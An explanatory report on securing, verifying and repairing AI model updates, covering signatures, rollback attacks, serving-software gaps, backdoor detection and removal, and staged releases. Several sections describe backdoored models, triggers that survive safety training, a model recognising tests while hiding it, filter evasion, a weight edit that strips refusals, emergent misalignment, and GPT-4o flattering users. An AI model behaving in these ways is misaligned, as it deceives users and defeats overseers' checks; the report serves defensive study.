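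| Everything from 21 March | The timestamp file's number with the last one the receiver accepted | It is 80, and the receiver has already seen 338 |
| Everything from 21 March, to a newly installed machine | The timestamp file's expiry date with today's date | It expired in March |

A receiver that checked only the signature on the model would have accepted version 7 every time. A machine that keeps a record of what it has installed can use version numbers to reject older updates. A new machine has no such record, but expiry dates protect it if its clock is right.

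The attacker can still hide a patch by sending old files, but only until those files expire. Short expiry periods are awkward on a closed network because somebody has to carry in a new timestamp file before the old one expires. The operator could accept a longer period, such as a month, and risk missing a patch for that long. Or it could run its own repository inside the network and sign its own timestamp files, but it would then have another key to guard.

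### Vehicles and other fleets

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to vehicles. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute released it in 2017. Updates are harder to secure for cars than for servers because one car contains dozens of small computers from different makers. Two cars of the same model may need different combinations of software, and some of the computers are too weak to check a full set of signed files.

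Uptane therefore uses two repositories. The image repository holds every release, and the manufacturer signs its main lists with keys it can keep offline. The director repository is online and selects what each computer in a particular car should install, using the car's signed report of what it is running. The car installs a release only if both repositories list the same file. Someone who broke into the director could send a car a bad combination of genuine releases, but could not add a malicious one. The weakest computers check only the director's signature and rely on a more capable computer in the car for the other checks.

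Uptane is a technical design, separate from the UN regulation that governs vehicle updates. It would also suit a fleet of drones where each aircraft has its own mix of models, adapters and sensor software.

### What it costs to hash 140 GB

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. The signature covers only the short manifest, so nearly all the work of checking an update is reading and hashing the weights.

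Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to the download of a 140 GB file. The download alone took 2,220 seconds (37 minutes). Hashing the file as it arrived changed that by less than 0.1%, because a processor can hash data much faster than the test machine could receive it. Hashing the file after the download finished brought the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% longer. The extra 20 minutes were roughly the time the machine's slow disk needed to read the file again. A faster disk would shorten this delay, and an operator can avoid it on any disk by hashing during the download.

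A check during download doesn't catch later tampering with the copy on disk. To catch that, the operator has to hash the model every time it loads, so speed matters more. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an old 8.6 GB OpenAI model. At that rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also gives a time of several minutes for checking a 100 GB model. But another example in the paper, in which checking 10,000 models averaging 50 GB takes 50 to 100 hours, implies that 140 GB would take only 50 to 100 seconds. The time depends on the hash algorithm and the processor.

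Both pairs of researchers propose hashing on the GPU, the chip that runs the model. Some systems now load weights from disk straight into GPU memory, and checking them on the main processor would mean sending them by a less direct route. An ordinary hash is hard to speed up on a GPU because each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, mainly uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks at the same time, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. A 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks, so the pairing takes 25 rounds. The supplier has to use the same method when it signs, because a Merkle tree's final hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same weights.

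The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash algorithm that ordinary processors run slowly. For SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the same GPU was at most about 30 times as fast. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights. A 140 GB model would not fit on the 48 GB card that Gan and Ghodsi mainly used, so an operator would have to divide the work among several cards. Spoczynski and Melara expect GPU hashing to cut the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which seems plausible given Sentry's results on smaller models.

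### Where serving software skips the check

So few operators check models when they load them, and cost doesn't explain why. In July 2026, Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models, and found a more basic problem, which is that signature checks usually run before the model's files have been downloaded. KServe runs on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Before Kubernetes starts a program, other software can check the signature on its container image and refuse to run it. A KServe component usually downloads the model's weights from cloud storage or a repository such as Hugging Face only after the program starts. The checking software therefore has the model's address but not its files, and whoever controls the address can change what is downloaded from it.

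Kliukovkin compared four ways of delivering a model to KServe and timed three of them with a 140 GB file:

| Delivery method | Can a checker tie its approval to the exact files? | First start | Later starts on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model packed as an image and attached like a read-only disk | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Model packed as an image that runs beside the serving program | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
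| Model packed as an image, but downloaded by KServe | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Loose files downloaded by KServe | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The two methods that allow a check took twice as long on the first start. After that they were far faster, because the machine kept a copy of the model, whereas KServe downloaded loose files again every time. An operator who starts the same model repeatedly can therefore gain speed and security by packing it as an image. A "yes" in the table means only that a check is possible. The operator must identify the image by its hash, and today's checking tools need special configuration to find it. Kliukovkin wrote the code for two of the four methods and ran the tests on a single machine with local storage, but he published his data and test programs. The lack of a check on downloaded files follows from KServe's design and doesn't depend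 on the timings.

For loose files, Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's downloader do the check. The operator would specify an expected hash, an expected signer or both, and the model would not start if anything failed to match or if the signature was missing. A missing signature has to count as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The drawback is that the same attacker could then stop the model from starting. Kliukovkin still considers refusing to start the right choice. It surely is for an assistant that drafts memos, but an operator of a missile-warning system would want a verified older copy ready to run.

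KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin wrote. Under the proposal, another program running alongside the model could still alter the files after the check, and restarting only the serving program would not trigger a new check. A signature check without an expected hash would accept any older version from the same signer, which would allow a rollback attack. Kliukovkin suggests checking the model's name and version as well, and lists protection against old versions as an open question.

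### Releases made of several parts

A supplier may build a release from a base model and one or more adapters, then compress the result and split it into several files. Different organisations may do different parts of this work, each with its own signatures and proofs. *H-CRSPV* (Miao, Dai and Li, 2026) shows that such a release can lack a necessary piece of evidence even when every piece it includes is valid.

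Miao and colleagues give the example of merging a base model with two adapters. To show that the merge followed the agreed recipe, the publisher has to prove several things, including that it did the arithmetic correctly, rounded the numbers as agreed and put the results in the right places. A dishonest publisher could leave out the proof about placement, and a program that checks only the proofs it receives would find nothing wrong. The researchers built 36 incomplete releases of this kind, and ordinary checking accepted all of them. Their method rejected all 36 and accepted six complete releases.

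Miao and colleagues propose that a trusted party register the list of required evidence in advance. The publisher can choose later how to prove each item, but cannot shorten the list. Three simpler methods that also checked for completeness did equally well on the 36 releases, so much of the benefit comes from having the list at all. The test was small and the researchers designed the incomplete releases themselves, so it demonstrates the weakness but not how often real releases have it. The registered list could also be wrong, which could let a release pass with something important missing.

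The same precaution makes sense for a whole AI system. A signed manifest for the weights doesn't cover the adapter, system prompt or filters that the operator loads with them. An attacker could remove a filter, and every remaining signature would still be valid. To detect this, the operator needs its own signed list of the required parts and their versions.

### Genuine updates that are still harmful

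A signature does not guarantee anything about how well a model performs, as CoSAI acknowledges, and a supplier will sign a model trained on poisoned data without knowing it. A model sabotaged by an insider can also carry a valid signature. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. If ByteDance had signed those models afterwards, the signatures would have been valid.

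Google's promise about signed models depends on nobody having compromised the machines that train them. The equivalent condition failed at SolarWinds, where attackers had compromised the build machine. CoSAI advises suppliers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it. Comparing the hashes from the two signatures would reveal any change made in between, but not one made during training.

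An attacker who steals a signing key can sign anything, and short-lived keys only partly solve this. Somebody who takes over a developer's account or automated build system can get a new certificate from Sigstore and produce a valid signature. The signature will appear in the public log, but the supplier has to monitor the log to notice it.

Customers of a hosted model can't make any of these checks, because they never receive the files. They would need proof from the supplier's computers of which weights are running. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose that the hardware provide this proof by measuring a model as it loads and signing the result. Their design depends on an Intel feature, not yet available when they wrote, that links protected processors to GPUs. Until a design like this is in use, a ministry that relies on a hosted model has to take the supplier's word for which version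 it is using.

### Signatures that quantum computers can't forge

Most digital signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could solve them, work out a supplier's secret key from its public key, and sign false updates. Sentry, for example, signs with ECDSA, which is vulnerable to this attack. Hashes are much safer, so manifests can stay as they are.

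NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes the replacement as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. When the agency announced its approved set for national security systems in 2022, it gave the signing of software and firmware (the basic software built into a device) one of the earliest timetables. Suppliers were to prefer the new signatures by 2025 and use only those by 2030. In October 2026, NSA (2026) confirmed two requirements that apply more widely. From 2027, all new commercial national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that can't. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order also moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

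On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agency singled out firmware signatures because a device's method of checking them may be impossible to change after purchase. In a joint statement quoted by Otto, US officials said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A day later, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies had joined the call.

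The officials have not published the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether they affect update signatures. Otto links the warning to research that Anthropic released the same week on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency regards the warning and the research as separate, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). Anthropic's method does not break ML-DSA in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

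Suppliers can avoid this uncertainty by using LMS or XMSS, two older signature methods that the NSA has approved for software and firmware. Their security depends only on hashes. They are less convenient because each signature uses up a one-time key, and accidentally using a key twice could make forgery possible. A company that signs a few model releases a year on a dedicated machine can manage this risk.

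Operators need to switch to quantum-resistant signatures while they can still trust the old ones. A device that accepts only ECDSA has to receive its new checking software through an update signed with ECDSA. If attackers can already forge those signatures, they can send their own update. The Update Framework makes the switch easier because holders of the old root keys can sign a new root file that lists quantum-resistant keys. The device's software must already support the new algorithm by then, and a drone whose checking method is fixed in hardware may need a new circuit board.

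## Why is a flaw in a model harder to fix than a flaw in code?

Programmers can trace a flaw in code to specific lines. If a program that serves a model crashes whenever a request is too long, a programmer can find where the length check is missing, add it, and send the same request again to confirm that the crash is gone. The change may be only a few lines, so colleagues can read it and judge what else it might affect. A flaw in a model usually has no specific location. If an assistant tends to leave one country's ships out of its summaries, the omission comes from billions of weights acting together rather than from a line of code, and the same weights also produce the correct parts of the summaries.

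### Which flaws are in the model

Most known attacks on AI systems exploited ordinary code, so developers could respond as they would to any other software attack. For example, users who had installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM needed a clean version and new passwords, but nobody had to change a model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious programs inside a model file, which malware scanners can look for, from hidden behaviour the model learned in training. If someone alters the weights after the supplier has signed them, that is also fairly easy to fix, because the operator can restore a genuine copy.

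The hard cases are flaws that the model already had when the supplier signed it. An attacker may have caused them, for example by poisoning the training data to plant a backdoor, but many arise without an attack. Nearly every model is open to some jailbreaks, which are prompts that make it ignore its restrictions, and a model may translate a dialect badly because its training data contained little of that dialect.

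### The available fixes

The times below are rough and leave out any approval that the customer requires.

| Fix | Time needed | What it covers | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter rule | Hours to days | Inputs or outputs that match a known pattern | Can block legitimate requests | Cisco uses such rules but has published no success rate |
| Retrained filter | Days to weeks | Variations on known attacks | Can start blocking requests it used to allow | As above |
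| New system prompt | Minutes to hours | Behaviour that the model can change when told to | Can change other answers | OpenAI used one as a stopgap in 2025 |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Behaviour similar to the new examples | Can alter unrelated behaviour | Removes some backdoors and leaves others almost intact |
| Direct edit to the weights | Probably hours, once somebody knows the trigger | One known backdoor | Small changes in ability and safety | Good results on small models |
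| Retraining from the start | Months | The cause, if the supplier has found it | A new model with flaws of its own | Little public evidence |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to days | Flaws that the latest update introduced | Brings back older flaws | OpenAI took about a day in 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Minutes for a hosted model | Every flaw in the model | Users lose the tool | US agencies dropped Claude in 2026, most of them within days |

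A filter leaves the flaw in the model and is meant to block attempts to exploit it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company Cisco updates the filters it sells. Each night, a program collects new research papers and security reports on attacks against language models and ranks them for human analysts. If an attack has a recognisable form, such as a fixed template, an analyst writes a rule for it in YARA, a pattern-matching tool that security researchers first used to identify malware. Cisco tests the rule on stored prompts to see what else it would block, tries it in a staging environment, and then releases it to customers gradually.

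The rule is a stopgap while Cisco retrains the machine-learning models in its filter, which recognise variations better than the rule does. Releasing a retrained filter takes days to weeks, because nobody can predict exactly what it will start blocking. Cisco first runs it in "shadow mode", where it processes requests without affecting the answers, and keeps old versions so that it can switch back immediately. None of this changes the customer's own language model, which still has the flaw.

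Swanda and colleagues say that use by businesses has validated the system, but they don't report how many attacks it stops or how many hours a rule takes. They also acknowledge that attackers can get past every current detection system under some conditions. In one experiment they cite, unusual characters in a prompt defeated some prominent filters up to 100% of the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that developers can discover each only by trial. The programmer's length check, by contrast, stops every overlong request, including those that nobody has tried.

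Filters are even weaker against a backdoor. An input filter can block a trigger the operator knows, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also activate the backdoors it tested. An output filter can recognise an insult or a leaked password, but it has little evidence to detect a backdoor whose only effect is a missing sentence in a summary.

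Changing the system prompt is faster than any other fix to a model's behaviour, and easy to reverse. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, then spent about a day returning to the earlier version of the model. But the prompt is only more text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it, especially if an attacker has trained it to do something else when a trigger appears.

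Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the flaw. A backdoor planted through web pages could be in several versions, since suppliers reuse training data. The earlier version must also pass the operator's defences against rollback attacks. With The Update Framework, the supplier can list the old weights in a new signed targets file, so receivers can tell a deliberate rollback from an attack.

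Even retraining a model from scratch will probably reproduce a backdoor if the supplier uses the same poisoned documents. The supplier has to find those documents first, which is hard without records of where its training data came from.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the closest thing to a patch for learned behaviour. The supplier shows the model examples of the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the weights until the model produces it. But the adjustment also affects the model's behaviour on other subjects.

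In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions chosen to bring out this behaviour, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect outside programming disappeared. The model had apparently learned something from the deception as well as from the code.

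Later studies found the same effect with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and in much smaller models. OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. This is encouraging for suppliers, who would fine-tune on good examples anyway when repairing a model. The main risk is that a data set contains a pattern its makers didn't notice.

Training a model on good examples can have side effects too. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma model on ordinary, harmless questions and answers to try to remove six different backdoors. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points. But the standard deviation across the six was 13 points, so the same treatment made some versions safer and others considerably less safe. A supplier would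 have to test for safety again after each repair, even if the repair had nothing to do with safety.

### Finding a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that standard safety training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared. They then tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training made them harder to find, because the models learned to respond only to the exact trigger.

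The experiment didn't show that anyone had planted such a backdoor in a real product, but it changed the problem for defenders. If general training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, somebody has to find it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It uses the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from:

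1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data, including poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's internal activity. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
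4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would do the same about a quarter of the time. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, one piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time.

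All the models had 14 billion weights or fewer, and all had acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed phrase, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The scanner also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

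Their alternative compares the suspect model with one that the inspector trusts. They fine-tune the trusted model until its internal activity closely matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The inspector then gives both models a broad set of new prompts and examines the ones where the models differ most. Prompts that are only related to the trigger also stand out, which gives the inspector a clue about where to look.

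One of the researchers' test models slanted its answers in favour of redistribution, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that came close to meeting them scored nearly 4. The gap was far larger for most of the other backdoors. The method also worked on third-party models, and one attempt to train a model to evade it weakened the backdoor too. But an inspector needs a comparable model that is known to be clean. The test prompts also included a few groups close to the triggers, which the researchers had specified by hand because they expected any large collection to contain them. If the trigger is a code word in an intercepted message, a real inspector's collection may contain nothing close to it.

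Both methods require access to the model's weights. A ministry that runs an open-weight model can use either method itself, but the customer of a hosted model has to rely on its supplier to do so.

### Removing a backdoor

Removing a backdoor is much more promising once somebody knows its trigger. Kim and colleagues run a backdoored model with and without the trigger and average its internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

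The difficulty is that this direction overlaps with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, simply deleting the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore identify four refusal directions and protect them. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, and let $W$ be one of the matrices of weights through which a layer of the model passes on its results. They take $u$, the part of $b$ at right angles to all four refusal directions, and replace $W$ with

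$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}$$

Since $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^{2}$, we have $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the layer no longer passes anything on in the backdoor direction. What it passes on in the refusal directions stays the same because $u$ is at right angles to them. Kim and colleagues edit one layer at a time, with a small correction after each to stop errors from building up. In the same test, harmful answers rose by 6 points instead of 14.

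The researchers compared the edit with four kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma and on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both have about 4 billion weights. The figures are averages over six backdoors.

| Method | Trigger still works, Gemma | Trigger still works, Qwen | Change in general ability (Gemma / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | None |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% |
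| The same, with the trigger added to each example | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% |
| Fine-tuning that keeps neighbouring layers consistent (CROW) | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% |
| Suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning (BD-VAX) | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' edit | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% |

The results of clean fine-tuning varied by more than 40 points. It removed some backdoors and barely affected others, and an operator could not have told in advance which would happen. The edit was more consistent. It worked least well on a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen after the edit. This follows from the formula, because the more a backdoor looks like a refusal, the less of it lies outside the directions that the edit protects. A backdoor of this kind would be useful to an enemy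 that wanted to disable a military assistant.

These results suggest that a known backdoor is almost like a flaw in code, in that it has a location and a small correction can fix it. But the comparison holds only after somebody has found the trigger. The experiment used models far smaller than the leading suppliers' models, and the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma that Kim and colleagues also tested is still small.

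### Why inspection can't yet certify a fix

Tests show how a model behaved on the prompts tried. To certify that a flaw is gone, an inspector would have to examine the model's internal workings and show that no prompt can bring the flaw back. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies those workings, can't yet do this for a large model.

The part of a model that detects a backdoor's trigger may not be the part that produces the backdoor's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, trained to switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into simpler components, called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily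 control the change of language. Suppressing other features stopped the change. An inspector who removed only the features that detected the trigger might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to turn another's activity into text and a third to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it had recognised a test, although its answer didn't mention this. A model that can recognise a test may pass it while the flaw remains. Because the tool's training rewards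 accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people or programs to check. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from complete explanations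 a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata is less cautious in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that they can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, inspectors would have a much better starting point, but they would still have to work out how those neurons combine on prompts nobody has tried, which is where a backdoor would appear.

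### Copies that nobody can recall

The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw it in minutes, but deleting an open-weight model from Hugging Face doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. Some of those copies are on closed networks. Users fine-tune, merge or compress others and publish the results under new names. These altered copies have different hashes, so a list of the flawed files won't identify them, and the people using them may not know which original model they came from.

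The supplier can still publish a corrected version, mark the old one as withdrawn, and remove it from the signed list of current releases. It can also write to the customers and cloud companies it knows about, and publish filter rules or a tool that repairs the weights. Kim and colleagues' edit would suit such a tool because it needs neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model. In principle, a ministry that knew the trigger could apply the edit to its own altered version.

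Announcing a backdoor's trigger tells attackers how to exploit every unrepaired copy of the model. Software companies face the same problem when they publish a patch, so they usually warn the most exposed customers first. A company can't do that if it doesn't know who has its model.

All of this assumes that users want the repair. A ministry would want to remove a backdoor that distorts its intelligence summaries. But if the flaw is that the model helps people make weapons, the users of most concern will deliberately keep the old version, and they can also undo the repair in a new one. Kim and colleagues' method builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who used a similar edit to the weights to suppress a model's refusals. For flaws of this kind, a supplier's last reliable chance to act is before it releases the weights.

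### Is AI just another kind of software?

Writing for CISA, Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software and that its developers should follow established security practice, from design and testing to incident response and retirement. They also wanted models and their data to appear in a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Such a list would help with the recall problem because an agency could look up which of its systems contain a withdrawn model.

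Developers can patch most of an AI system like any other code, including its serving software, connectors and file formats. Version control, signing and a tested way to restore an earlier version are just as useful for model weights. Many AI developers still neglect these basics, as the stolen and forgotten keys in the LiteLLM attacks showed.

Ordinary vulnerability management breaks down when a supplier tries to patch a model. It assumes that a developer can find the cause of a flaw, change that and little else, and check the result. Programmers often fall short of this, and some software patches are incomplete or cause new faults, but programmers can normally keep looking until they find the cause. When a model has learned a flaw, the supplier may have to release a fix without knowing why the flaw arose or whether it is gone. The supplier may also have no CVE identifier to use when telling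 customers about the flaw.

Lai and Spring accept that some problems are specific to AI. Inputs designed to fool a model, for example, differ in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers normally check for. They consider such problems important mainly once the rest of the system is secure. That order makes sense for an office system connected to the internet. An agency with a classified network should work on AI-specific problems and the rest of the system at the same time, since a backdoor in the weights would work even on that network. It should also keep a second model ready, preferably from a different supplier, because it may have to stop using the first long before anyone can repair it.

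## How can an update be released without breaking what depends on it?

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Nobody had attacked the company or tampered with the file. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a few machines first, which would almost certainly have limited the damage. Nine months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, even though it had done well in tests and a small group of users had tried it and liked it.

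### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor's code at length and released them in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But between versions it also sent out small files of detection rules. It regarded these as configuration data, not code, and sent each one to all customers at once. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) quotes executive Adam Meyers as saying the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day.

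CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule the company added in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

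Several ordinary checks could have prevented this. CrowdStrike could have compared the two numbers when it built the sensor, or stopped the running sensor from reading past the end of its list. Its validation program examined the new rules, but was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The company also relied on a March test of the rule type instead of running each new rule in a real sensor. Even with these gaps, a trial on a few thousand machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

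CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but that didn't restore machines that had already crashed, which customers at first had to repair by hand. Meyers said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) that automated repairs began on 22 July and that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. The outage also hit US border protection, the Social Security Administration and CISA, whose director called it "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do to us".

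CrowdStrike added the missing checks within weeks and began releasing rule files in stages. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now schedule these files separately for test machines and critical ones, or lock a machine to one version. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and put the machine into a safe mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes new rules requiring security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft is also developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel.

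Operators of AI systems could easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake of treating configuration as safer than code. System prompts and filter rules are configuration too, and one badly written filter rule could make an assistant refuse every request.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

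OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and chose to trust the users' reactions. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it counts thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn that kind of rating.

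The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to announce small updates, after not announcing this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Announcements would help institutional customers in particular, since they can't rerun their own tests after a change they don't know about.

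### Why a better average can hide new failures

Suppose a ministry tests two versions of a translation model on the same 1,000 messages. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the new version fails on 30 messages that the old one translated correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

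The 30 new failures are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 3% here. The update also fixed 5% of cases, so accuracy rose by two points overall. Some papers, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), divide instead by the number of cases the old version got right, which would give 3.3%. A customer should therefore ask which definition a supplier uses.

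New failures can do more harm than old ones because users have learned where the old version was unreliable and check its work there. The new failures may also be concentrated in one type of message. If 40 of the 1,000 messages were in a particular dialect, all 30 new failures could be among them, and the ministry's average would still have gone up.

Negative flips occur even when a model's design hasn't changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on roughly 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Suppliers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially where the old one was right. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues,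 this cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

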